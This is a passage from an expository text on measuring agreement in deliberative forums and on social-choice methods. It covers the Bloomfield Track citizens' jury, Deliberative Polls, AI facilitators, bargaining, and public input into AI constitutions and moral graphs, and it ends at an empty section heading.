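People can agree on what a choice is about while wanting different outcomes. One sign of this is that their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that all their rankings fit one left-to-right order of the options, and each person likes options less the further they lie on either side of their favourite. For the Bloomfield Track, the obvious order runs from most access to least: bitumen, gravel, stabilising the slopes, leaving the road alone, and closing it. Someone whose favourite is stabilising the slopes may rank either gravel or leaving the road alone second, but must prefer gravel to bitumen and leaving the road alone to closing it.

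The political theorist Christian List proposed measuring the largest share of people whose rankings fit the same order of the options. The analyst finds this share by checking every possible order. A high share makes it more likely that one option can beat each of the others in a majority vote.

These were the jurors' final rankings:

| Jurors | Ranking, from best to worst | Fits the access order? |
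|---|---|---|
| 5 | Close, leave, stabilise, gravel, bitumen | Yes |
| 3 | Leave, close, stabilise, gravel, bitumen | Yes |
| 2 | Stabilise, leave, gravel, close, bitumen | Yes |
| 1 | Close, stabilise, leave, gravel, bitumen | No |
| 1 | Close, stabilise, leave, bitumen, gravel | No |

The share that fits rose from 9 out of 12 jurors (0.75) before the discussion to 10 out of 12 (0.83) after it. A change of one juror is too small to show that deliberation gave the group a more orderly view of the choice.

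The two who don't fit may have been ranking the options by environmental harm while the others ranked them by access. Both wanted the road closed but preferred stabilising the slopes to leaving them alone, which makes sense for someone who thinks an open road should at least not wash soil downhill.

No other order would do better, because under any order at least two jurors' preferences are not single-peaked. One of three options (closing, leaving and stabilising) must lie between the other two, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks that middle option last of the three. Eight jurors ranked stabilising last of the three, two ranked leaving last and two ranked closing last.

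Niemeyer and Dryzek also think that the jurors came to see the decision as a choice between closing the road and keeping it open in any form. As evidence, they report that the jurors who said their preferences had changed significantly were the ones who had switched sides on closure. The rankings fit this interpretation less well, because a juror who cared only about keeping the road open would have ranked closure last, and nobody did. Niemeyer and Dryzek accept that the two-way choice explains only part of the final pattern.

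Campaigners can also create a shared order. Before Australians voted on whether to become a republic, organisers held a Deliberative Poll. The share of participants who fitted a single order was the same before and after the discussion, but the order changed. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe the first order as running from elitist to non-elitist options. They suggest that it came from a campaign that attacked the proposed model as a "politician's republic". Afterwards, the order ran from monarchy to republic. Organisers who calculate the share should therefore also ask participants what they think separates the options.

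### Checking whether reasons match choices

Good discussion should also help people connect their choices to their reasons. In a group with high intersubjective consistency, any two people's choices differ about as much as their reasons do.

Niemeyer and Dryzek measured this by comparing every possible pair of jurors, 66 pairs in all:

1. Correlate the pair's Q sorts, to see how far they agree on reasons.
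2. Correlate their rankings of the five options, to see how far they agree on choices.
3. Calculate how closely the two kinds of agreement go together across all the pairs.

With five options, the correlation between two rankings is 1 minus one-twentieth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. If one juror ranked the options "close, leave, stabilise, gravel, bitumen" and a second swapped only the first two, their correlation is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. The correlation between the first juror and a third who chose "stabilise, leave, gravel, close, bitumen" is 1 − 14/20 = 0.3. If the group is consistent, the first juror's Q sort should also be more similar to the second's than to the third's.

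Before the discussion, whether two jurors had similar reasons was almost unrelated to whether they wanted the same thing done (the correlation was −0.12). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.75.

The jurors may never have thought much about the road and simply formed clearer opinions over four days. To test this explanation, Niemeyer and Dryzek divided the pairs by viewpoint. Pairs of Preservationists and pairs of other jurors were both slightly consistent at the start. The mismatch was in pairs that combined a Preservationist with another juror, where the correlation rose from −0.27 to 0.75. Niemeyer and Dryzek conclude that jurors did have opinions beforehand, but that the campaigns' claims about the reef and access had led people with similar concerns to different choices. The evidence for this is thin, because the early correlations within each group were weak and all 66 pairs came from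 the same twelve people.

The measure could also give a low score to a group that fully agreed, because if every juror had the same reasons and the same ranking, there would be no variation to correlate. The later Deliberative Reason Index avoids this by using the size of the gap between a pair's two correlations. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) applied the index to 19 forums, including the Bloomfield jury.

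The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between a pair's agreement on reasons and its agreement on choices. Suppose there are two pairs, one with agreement of 0.6 on reasons and 0.5 on choices, and the other with 0.4 and −0.1. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 0.3, and the index is 0.4. A score of 1 means that every pair agreed on choices exactly as much as on reasons.

The Bloomfield jury's index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. If jurors' reasons were unrelated and each juror ranked the five options at random, the average gap would be about 0.42 and the index about 0.16, so the jury began below the level expected by chance and finished well above it.

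The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. The best evidence that discussion caused the rise comes from a Swedish study, Uppsala Speaks, where the index rose in both groups that deliberated but not in a third that only filled in the questionnaires. Across all the forums, the average gain from taking part was 0.113. The analysis used answers from 387 of the 722 participants, and all the forums were in Western countries.

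The organisers' choices at the start made the biggest difference. Groups tended to improve more when they first spent time building trust and writing their own rules for the discussion. This preparation mattered most on complex issues. Without it, a promise that the group's conclusions would directly influence policy seemed to make reasoning on those issues worse, perhaps because people began to argue strategically.

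However, the index can score random answers as consistent. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated a version that compares how reasons relate to choices in two halves of a group. Random answers scored about 0.39 with 30 people and 0.68 with 100. This happens because two correlations close to zero are also close to each other, and the formula treats that closeness as consistency. Veri's correction gives such cases less weight, which lowers the two scores to 0.13 and −0.09.

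The correction made little difference to the results from real forums. In a forum in the Swiss city of Winterthur, the index rose from 0.22 to 0.54 without the correction and from 0.22 to 0.52 with it. Random answers are a greater worry when researchers use the index on language models, as Flechtner does, or on large surveys where many people may click through without reading.

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity could not easily explain a rise in the index, because people who gave in to the group would change their choices but not their reasons, widening the gap between agreement on choices and agreement on reasons. This holds only if people already agree on choices at least as much as on reasons. In the Bloomfield jury, average agreement on choices started lower, rising from 0.13 to 0.72, while average agreement on reasons rose only from 0.45 to 0.52. Jurors who went along with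 the majority would therefore have narrowed the gap and raised the index.

The older measure is more reassuring here. If all the jurors had drifted towards the same ranking regardless of their reasons, that would not obviously explain why the correlation rose to 0.75. The jurors also answered privately, so they had little to gain by pretending.

### Agreement that comes from the group

People can agree more after a discussion without having weighed the arguments well. In group polarisation, a group that leans one way before a discussion leans further that way afterwards. Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, summarise two explanations. According to social comparison theory, people move towards the majority because they want its approval or assume it is right. According to persuasive arguments theory, a group that leans towards closing a road, for example, will think of more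 reasons to close it, so its members sincerely change their minds after hearing mostly arguments for one side.

*Deliberative Distortions?* defines polarisation and two related effects, using attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Homogenisation:** the spread of attitudes in the group, measured by the standard deviation, gets smaller.
- **Polarisation:** the group's average moves towards whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start.
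- **Domination:** the average moves towards the starting position of the group's socially advantaged members, such as men or people with more education or income.

The first two measures can be applied to the Bloomfield jury by scoring each juror's first choice from 0 for bitumen to 1 for closure, in equal steps. The average rose from 0.54 to 0.85 and the standard deviation fell from 0.32 to 0.19, so the jury both polarised and homogenised. But if one juror who initially favoured the road as it was had favoured bitumen instead, the starting average would have been 0.48. The same final result would then count as the opposite of polarisation, because the jury would have moved away from the nearer end. These measures describe how a group's preferences changed, but an organiser needs other evidence to find out why.

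Across many groups, though, if social pressure drove most changes in attitude, groups should homogenise, polarise and move towards their advantaged members much more than half the time. The researchers examined 372 small groups in 21 Deliberative Polls, for a total of 2,601 combinations of group and issue. Attitudes homogenised in 59.5 percent of these cases and polarised in 45.4 percent. Groups moved towards their advantaged members in 45 to 49 percent, depending on the kind of advantage.

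The average effects were also small. The standard deviation shrank by 0.013, a tenth of the fall in the Bloomfield example, although the scales are not strictly comparable. Individual opinions did change, with the average participant moving by about 0.2. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and when each kind of advantage was considered separately, the advantaged moved slightly further than the disadvantaged.

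Fishkin was one of the researchers. Besides confidential questionnaires, his polls have other features that should reduce social pressure. Participants don't have to reach a joint decision, and moderators discourage shows of hands. Organisers also assign people to groups at random, which makes each group more likely to hear a mix of views. The findings are therefore good evidence that discussion doesn't have to distort opinions, but they don't apply to a meeting that has to agree on a text.

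*Deliberative Distortions?* warns that when a meeting aims for consensus, people have a reason to go along with whichever view is gaining support, and that public votes may have a similar effect. Niemeyer and colleagues mention British Columbia's 2004 citizens' assembly on electoral reform, which was drafting a referendum question. Towards the end, members felt pressure to join a consensus so that their proposal would have more influence on the vote.

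### Values that people mention only in private

Even when nobody feels pressured, a group may leave out things its members care about. Cebrián-Piqueras, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating across individual and deliberative values*, studied this in Gifhorn, a district in northern Germany with a history of grassland restoration. The 16 participants included farmers, conservationists, officials and researchers. Each first sorted 22 statements about why grasslands matter. They then split into five groups of three or four, and each group discussed the same statements and produced one joint sort.

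The researchers looked for shared viewpoints in both sets of sorts and counted a value as important if it scored at least 2 out of 3 in any viewpoint:

| Kind of value | Important in individual sorts | Important in group sorts |
|---|---|---|
| Nature's worth in itself | 3 | 3 |
| Nature's usefulness to people | 2 | 2 |
| People's relationships with nature | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 |

The groups added nothing new to the list. Care for the land and the beauty of the landscape stayed on it, but cultural identity, a feeling of home, relaxation, and effects on health and mood all dropped out. Recordings of the discussions suggest how. When one group came to the statement about home, a participant said, "As a group, I think it would be more neutral." Grassland might feel like home to some people but not to someone who grew up in a city, so the group placed the statement in the middle.

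The method probably caused some of the loss. Five joint sorts have less room for variety than 16 individual ones, and a value that only a few people hold strongly tends to rank lower when a group must agree on one ranking. The wording also changed from "I value grasslands" to "We value grasslands", which encourages people to leave out personal attachments. But an organiser who reports only a group's joint view will have the same problem, whatever the cause.

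The researchers found no link between how far a person's sort was from their group's and how unequal they perceived power to be. People whose sorts were further from their group's were more likely to trust the institutions running the process and less likely to say the result matched their own values. So some participants apparently accepted, perhaps willingly, a ranking they knew was not theirs. The study tested more than a dozen factors with only 16 people, so some of these links may be due to chance.

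Participants did not sort the statements individually again after the discussion, so the study can't show whether they had changed their minds or only their public answers. Cebrián-Piqueras and colleagues recommend adding a second individual sort in future research.

### An AI that looks for agreement and one that looks for gaps

A facilitator can influence which views a group hears. Xia and colleagues tested two kinds of AI facilitator with four groups of four master's students in the Netherlands. Each group held two 15-minute online discussions, each with a different AI facilitator. One discussion was about making homeowners improve their buildings' energy performance, and the other was about expanding wind power in the North Sea.

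One AI summarised the discussion, pointed out common ground and suggested compromises. The other used profiles based on a national survey of more than 12,000 people. It chose a profile whose view the group had not heard and presented that person's likely objections with supporting evidence. Both sent a message after every two and a half minutes of chat.

With the AI that looked for common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they had already leaned. The clearest shift was in a group where three of the four students opposed the policy at the start. With the AI that raised missing views, most groups became more moderate. Students said this AI helped them understand the reasons behind other opinions, but it did not increase their respect or empathy for people who held them. They rated the first AI as better at finding common ground.

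These results are only suggestive. The groups started with different average attitudes, and one unusual group could account for much of the difference. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. Moving towards the middle is also not always an improvement, since a group may have good reasons to lean strongly towards a policy. Still, the experiment illustrates a risk. In a one-sided group, the common ground is likely to be the majority's position, and an AI that keeps repeating it may make that position look stronger than its arguments justify.

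### Checks on a reported agreement

No single measure can prove that an agreement is genuine, but an organiser can look for the most likely problems. For the Bloomfield Track, the checks could work as follows:

1. **Private answers before and after.** Ask everyone to rate the main reasons and rank all five options, not only to name a favourite. In the real jury, this was how researchers could tell that most of the minority had closure as their second choice.
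2. **A private ballot on the final text.** Suppose ten people raise their hands for closure but only seven support it on paper. Three of them went along in public, and the council should not report their support as real.
3. **A question about what the result leaves out.** Ask each person to name anything important to them that is missing from the group's statement. This could recover values such as a feeling of home, which people may have thought too personal for a joint text.
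4. **A follow-up survey.** Repeat the private questions after a month or two. If support for closure has fallen, ask why, because people may have escaped the group's influence, forgotten the evidence or heard a new argument from a neighbour.
5. **A comparison group.** Where the budget allows, have similar people answer both questionnaires without taking part in the discussion. Any change they also show probably came from events outside the meeting or from answering twice.
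6. **A minority statement.** Invite those who disagree to write their own text and attach it to the report unedited. The facilitator should offer this to everyone in private, because someone who has stayed silent through four days of discussion is unlikely to ask for it.

A private ballot won't identify people who sincerely changed their minds after hearing only one side, so the organiser also has to look at the arguments the jury heard. If the jury has heard six reasons to close the road and one to keep it open, the organiser could invite a resident who depends on the road to speak before the final ballot.

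## Reaching a decision while people still disagree

An organiser who has measured the disagreement that remains after a discussion may still have to produce a decision. Voting is the obvious way, but with three or more options the result can depend on how the organiser runs the vote.

### Coal, gas or wind

Suppose 100 voters have to choose one new source of power for their town, and rank the options like this:

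| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Coal | Gas | Wind |
| 33 | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| 32 | Wind | Coal | Gas |

Coal beats gas by 67 votes to 33, gas beats wind by 68 to 32, and wind beats coal by 65 to 35. Whatever the town builds, about two-thirds of the voters would have preferred one of the other options. This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though each voter ranks the options consistently. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

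A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of voting, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. If the town first votes between coal and gas, coal wins and then loses to wind. If it starts with gas and wind, coal wins in the end, and if it starts with wind and coal, gas does.

A cleverer rule can't remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

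- It accepts any rankings the voters may have, and always gives a consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No single voter decides the result alone.

The Habermas Machine picks its winner with the Schulze method, which does not meet the third condition. In this example, the method would disregard wind's win over coal, the narrowest of the three, and choose coal.

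Duncan Black had taken a different approach in 1948, by limiting the rankings that voters may have. He showed that at least one option beats or ties with every other if voters' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be put in one left-to-right order in which each voter likes options less the further they are to either side of that voter's favourite. Political scientists call an option that beats or ties with every other a Condorcet winner. If the voters are lined up in the same order as their favourite options, the middle voter's favourite is such an option.

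The natural order here is coal, gas, wind. Only the 32 wind supporters don't fit it, because they put gas last. If they come to rank wind first, gas second and coal last, gas now beats coal by 65 to 35 and still beats wind by 68 to 32, although nobody's first choice has changed. Gas wins both votes because the 50th and 51st voters in the line-up favour it, and everyone on the wind side of them also prefers it to coal, while everyone on the coal side prefers it to wind.

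Not all 32 have to change. If 18 of them do, gas beats coal by 51 to 49.

After the full change, the coal and wind supporters both lose their first choice but get their second. If the town had counted only first choices, coal would have won, even though 65 people ranked it last.

The wind supporters may have had good reasons for their original ranking, though. They might think new gas pipelines would tie the town to gas for decades, while a coal plant would be easier to close. Further discussion might not change their minds.

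### Thirteen issues in nine Deliberative Polls

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used nine Deliberative Polls to test whether discussion brings people's rankings closer to a single order. Six of the polls, run for Texas electricity companies, asked how to meet demand for power, and three of those also asked people to rank goals such as low cost and environmental quality. The other three covered Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and, in New Haven, Connecticut, the local airport and whether nearby towns should share property-tax revenue.

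For each issue, they calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one order. In the energy example, that share is 68 percent before the wind supporters change their ranking and 100 percent afterwards. Across the 13 issues it rose by an average of 10 percentage points, but the rise depended on how much public attention an issue had already received:

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
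|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies, tax sharing) | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 |
| Moderate (electricity goals) | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 |
| High (republic, monarchy, airport) | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 |

The high-attention issues had only three options each, which left less room for a rise, but the pattern held after a rough correction for this. List and colleagues suggest that people had already talked those issues through before the polls began.

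The largest rise, from 52 to 80 percent, was on tax sharing in New Haven, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment within that poll. The organisers randomly assigned half of the small groups to discuss the airport first and half to discuss tax sharing first, and questioned everyone again between the two discussions. In each half, most or all of the rise on tax sharing came while the groups were discussing it. This is good evidence that the discussions caused the rise, rather than the briefing papers or conversations at home.

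People did not generally come to want the same thing. List and colleagues measured agreement on first choices by squaring each option's share and adding the results, which gives 1 if everyone has the same favourite. This measure rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. In the poll for one Texas company, CPL, 68 percent of those with a recorded first choice initially favoured wind or solar power. Afterwards, 47 percent favoured conservation, 30 percent fossil fuels and 16 percent wind or solar. Yet the share of participants whose rankings fitted one order rose from 39 to 52 percent. List and colleagues conclude that the more participants disagree, "the more they come to agree about what they are disagreeing about".

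The CPL figures can also be explained more simply, because discussion seems to have helped people form a preference more than it gave them a common view of the choice. A person without a single favourite can't have single-peaked preferences, and only 146 of the 216 participants had a recorded first choice before the discussion, compared with 206 afterwards. Among people with a first choice, the share who fitted one order fell from 58 to 54 percent. Two of the other Texas polls show the same pattern on electricity policies. This explanation fits the New Haven result less well, because the share among people with a first choice on tax sharing rose from 57 to 82 percent.

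Learning may also have played a part. On the ten issues with suitable data, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew most at the end of the weekend and by 5 points among the rest. But those participants may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as their interest in politics.

On all 13 issues, one option already beat or tied with every other before people met, so none of the polls shows discussion breaking a majority cycle. Closing the road also beat or tied with every other option in the Bloomfield jury's final rankings. Several researchers think cycles are rare in practice. If so, a shared order is useful mainly because it makes the winner easier to interpret as a middle position. The winner changed on eight of the issues after discussion, so an organiser who had held the vote without it would often have reached a different decision.

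### Does everyone have to see the same choice?

List and colleagues explain how discussion could produce a shared ordering of the options. Participants agree on what the choice is about and where each option lies along that dimension, and then each ranks the options by distance from their own favourite. In the energy example, they would see a trade-off between cost and the environment, with coal at the cheap, dirty end, wind at the expensive, clean end, and gas in between.

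Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that this requires a great deal of agreement. Voters must agree that cost and the environment are the values that matter, that there is a trade-off between them, and about how each option performs on both. A voter who thinks wind is both cheaper and cleaner than gas sees no trade-off. Someone who cares most about local jobs may not fit on the line.

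They must also mean the same thing by the words they use. In Ottonelli and Porello's example, people with different ideas of gender equality can see compulsory maternity leave as deeply egalitarian or deeply inegalitarian. If a group has to settle on one meaning before it can place the policies in order, it has to suppress a disagreement that matters to its members. Anyone who still ranks the options differently may then look irrational, even though they never accepted the group's description of the choice.

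The objection is stronger against this explanation than against using a vote. Black's result requires only that the rankings fit one order, and 32 wind supporters could move gas above coal for 32 different reasons. List and colleagues acknowledge that people might simply copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. The town could still build a gas plant, but if it announced that voters had chosen a balance between cost and the environment, that might be true of only a few of them.

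In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) found that discussion could even create cycles. In their simulations, voters strongly biased towards their own opinions tended to end up with inconsistent group preferences.

In *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) repeated the simulations with 51 voters, three options and random starting rankings. The voters take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, every other voter chooses a ranking that minimises bd₁² + (1 − b)d₂², where b is the voter's bias, d₁ is the distance from their own ranking and d₂ is the distance from the announced one. When b was below 0.73, no cycles remained. When b was between 0.73 and 0.85, under one of three distance measures, even groups that started without a cycle could finish with one.

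That measure counts the pairs of options that two people order differently. Suppose b is 0.8 and a voter hears the reverse of their own ranking, which is three pairs away. Staying gives 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while switching one pair gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, which is lower, so the voter switches one pair. If the announced ranking is only two pairs away, staying gives 0.8 and switching one pair gives 1, so the voter doesn't move. Movement therefore stops once no two voters hold exactly opposite rankings. The three rankings that produced the cycle over coal, gas and wind meet that condition, so a group that arrived at them would not move any further.

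Real participants hear reasons as well as rankings, and they don't start from random opinions. Sahrani built a second model in which people also revise their beliefs about where candidates stand on each issue, and in that model discussion did reduce cycles. The simulations suggest that stubborn groups may produce cycles, but they don't show how often real groups do. An organiser can prepare for a cycle by collecting full rankings and announcing before the vote what will happen if no option beats all the others.

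### Agreeing on an outcome for different reasons

A group may agree on what to do without agreeing on what the choice is about. Ottonelli and Porello note that in many countries, different strands of feminism and liberalism have supported gender quotas while holding very different ideas of equality. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a decision about a particular case without settling its moral foundations.

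Baker and colleagues apply the idea to expensive medicines that slightly extend the lives of people with terminal illnesses. Many of these medicines are poor value for money by the usual standards, but patients' groups and drug companies campaign for them, and the English health service has made exceptions for them. Surveys have not established what the public wants. In a review of 23 studies, eight found people would pay more to extend life near its end than for other health gains, 11 found they would not, and four had mixed results. In earlier research by the same team, the public divided almost evenly between two viewpoints, with about 10 percent holding a third.

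They therefore propose asking the same people about their principles, the policies they support, and which patients they would treat when the budget can't cover everyone. People may agree at any of these levels. Suppose a health service proposes a small fund with a fixed limit. One person supports it because dying patients are among the worst off. Another, who wants the most health for the money, accepts it because the limit protects the rest of the budget.

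Baker and colleagues give an invented example in which people with four different principles choose the same policy. They noted in 2021 that researchers had not yet studied empirically whether people who disagree about principles can agree on specific policies or cases.

People can accept the fund without giving up a principle or admitting they were wrong, and they can argue for the principle again when the next medicine comes up. This also makes the agreement fragile, because it gives little guidance about the next medicine. The people who lose most may not have taken part. Money spent on one group of patients can't be spent on another, which participants might overlook if they were only asked a general question about the fund. Asking them to choose between patients makes them face this trade-off, and some may withdraw their support when they see who would go without.

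### Bargaining

People who can't agree on one outcome may still trade. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among possible deals. Each deal is scored by multiplying the sides' gains, measured against having no deal. The deal with the highest score is the Nash bargaining solution.

Suppose supporters of wind and coal each score three plans from 0 to 10. If they can't agree, the town will go on buying electricity from elsewhere, which the wind side scores at 2 and the coal side at 4:

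| Plan | Wind side's score | Coal side's score | Gains over no deal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wind | 10 | 5 | 8 and 1 | 8 |
| Gas with some wind | 7 | 7 | 5 and 3 | 15 |
| Coal with filters | 4 | 9 | 2 and 5 | 10 |

The rule picks gas with some wind. Adding the scores would have picked mostly wind, by 15 to 14, and left the coal side barely better off than with no deal. Multiplying favours plans that give both sides a reasonable gain. Nash's full theory also allows mixtures of plans, such as a lottery between two, which this short list leaves out.

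Using bigger numbers doesn't give a side more influence. If the wind side doubled all its scores, including its score for no deal, every product would double and the choice would be the same. But the choice can change if one side's prospects without a deal change. Suppose the plans stay the same, but the coal side finds a cheaper supplier and can walk away more easily, so it now scores no deal at 6. It would reject the mostly wind plan, the product for gas with some wind would fall to 5 × 1 = 5, and coal with filters would win with 2 × 3 = 6.

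Under this rule, each side does at least as well as it would with no deal, which a majority vote doesn't guarantee. But a side with little to fall back on may get only a small improvement on a bad situation. The rule also doesn't protect people outside the negotiation, such as a village downwind of the coal plant. An organiser who chooses bargaining should ask who is absent, and whether one side's strong position comes from something the group considers unfair.

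*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a related calculation to writing a group statement. A language model builds the statement piece by piece to maximise the product of the participants' satisfaction. A statement that leaves one person's satisfaction close to zero will score badly however much everyone else likes it. This version of the calculation has no fallback position, so it doesn't reward people for being able to walk away.

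### Statements in proportion to the size of each group

When the group doesn't need a single answer straight away, an organiser can report several positions and give each a fair share of the space. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a way to do this with a language model. It collected written opinions from 100 people and condensed them into five statements. The model was used to predict how far each person would agree with any proposed statement, and to write new statements aimed at winning the support of a chosen subset of the participants.

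With 100 people and five statements, the method assigns each statement 20 people to represent. The set is unfair if at least 20 people would all give some statement outside the set a certain rating or higher, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level. A set with no such group satisfies balanced justified representation.

The equal numbers matter because they make the list reflect how many people hold each view. Suppose 80 residents want a wind farm and 20 oppose it. If the rule required only that everyone like something on the list, one statement for the wind farm and one against would pass, but a reader might think the town was evenly split. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up study, calls such a list highly misleading. Under the balanced rule, a list of five would have four statements from supporters and one from opponents. The follow-up also allows for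 statements that take up different shares of the total, for example because some are longer, so that a fifth of the people control a fifth of the total.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* distinguishes this aim from covering as many people as possible, which two statements would achieve here. Coverage helps a council find out which views exist, but to learn how common they are, it also needs the views represented in proportion.

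The losing side gets a place in the record that the majority can't take away, but no share in the decision. The town must still decide whether to build the wind farm. A very small group may not even get a place in the record. If five statements represent 100 people, each stands for 20, so a view held by 12 people isn't guaranteed a statement. With ten statements, each would stand for ten people and the 12 would qualify. An organiser should therefore decide how small a group the report must include before choosing the number of statements.

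*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses simulations to look for a representative set of viewpoints. This could be quick, but the viewpoints can represent real people only as well as the simulations do. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out that each person on platforms such as Polis judges only a small fraction of the statements. Its list of unexplored questions includes how people learn, persuade one another and handle conflicting preferences.

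In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) return to the search for one statement but give minorities a limited veto. Under their rule, the proportional veto core, a group of 35 percent of voters can reject an option if all its members prefer more than 65 percent of the options to it. They designed a method that samples people and statements to find an acceptable statement with high probability, and proved that no method can do this with fewer questions. They tested it on artificial preferences, so the results don't show how real groups would respond to the chosen statements.

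In the energy vote, such vetoes leave only gas once the wind supporters have moved it into second place. The 35 coal supporters can veto wind because they prefer two of the three options, or 67 percent, to it. The other 65 voters can veto coal. A group of 20 could veto nothing, because it would have to prefer more than 80 percent of the options to the one it rejected, and it prefers only 67 percent to its last choice. With hundreds of possible statements to choose from, the same 20 people could block the ones they all liked least.

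## Writing rules for AI systems from public input

An AI assistant serves people who disagree with one another. Its developer's rules affect how it replies when one user asks for advice about an abortion or another wants arguments against a religion. Since 2023, developers and researchers have asked members of the public to help write such rules. They put a question to hundreds of people, then must decide how to handle conflicting answers and turn the results into instructions a machine can follow.

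### From public votes to a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI. In this method, the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. An AI model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developer trains the assistant on those choices. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tried replacing Anthropic's own constitution with one drawn from public input.

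The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, excluding people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, which groups people by how they vote, to submit 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave. Moderators reduced these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements. The moderators counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. As a result, participants could not vote on a real question of values, one that matters more for systems that can act on their own.

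Polis found two opinion groups. Each statement's score was the product of the two groups' rates of agreement. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Since neither group's rate can exceed 1, a statement needed at least 72 percent agreement in both groups, or 85 percent in each if their rates were equal.

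*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The high cut-off partly addresses this, because neither opinion group could impose a principle that most of the other group rejected. But it didn't protect people whose views were in the minority in both groups.

The cut-off also removed both sides of some disputes. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the researchers left out both. The trained model still has to respond when a user's freedom conflicts with other people's welfare. Its answer will depend on the remaining principles and the rest of its training, and nobody can predict it from reading the constitution.

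Huang and colleagues emphasise how much people agreed. They measured the division on each statement as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, equivalent to a split of 87.5 to 12.5 percent if nobody passes. They suggest that public participation could rise above party divisions. However, many statements were requests for things few people would oppose, such as honesty and respect. One of the 75 final principles is that the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities".

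To see what difference the public's principles made, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, which the public's principles mentioned specifically. Raters also saw a small difference in harmfulness, but the paper's text and table label that measure in opposite ways, so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

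The public constitution also changed how the model handled disagreement. The model declined to give political opinions more often, which fits the public's preference for facts over opinion, but it explained why the moon landing was real when the other model refused to answer. These examples suggest that the principles had some effect, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed them. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

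### Asking for the value behind an opinion

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of involving the public in decisions about AI. One team thought that people who seem to disagree about values are often repeating slogans, and that better questions would reveal what they care about. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested this idea in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation.

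Participants chose one of three requests that a user might make to an AI assistant. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and the third from someone asking what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol had used on 6 January 2021. The process then had five steps:

1. A chatbot asks what the assistant should consider in its reply. If the person answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a choice they have made themselves or about someone they admire.
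2. It turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of what to pay attention to. On the abortion question, one card might look for ways to support the girl's own choice without pushing an agenda, and another for people in her life with more experience.
3. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
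4. If a majority says yes, the researchers add a link between the two values for that kind of situation. The links form a "moral graph".
5. PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, finds the leading values. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also gains from A's win over B.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given situation if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it against other concerns.

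The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. After seeing where their own value was placed, 89 percent of participants thought its position was fair. The value most common among people who had had or considered an abortion, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though a single value is weak evidence.

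They call value conflicts "often illusory" and leave out the roughly 4 percent they could not resolve. But their question was how an assistant should talk to a girl who is considering an abortion. Two people can agree on that and still disagree about whether abortion is wrong or should be legal. The graph is useful to a developer because it shows that this disagreement matters less for the task than one might expect, but it doesn't show that the disagreement is illusory.

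The stories may also have produced some of the agreement, because the researchers had GPT-4 make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that they don't know how easily a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing another group the same story in reverse, with the person moving from the "wiser" value to the other. If that group also thought the person had become wiser, the link would mean little.

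### Rules too general to use

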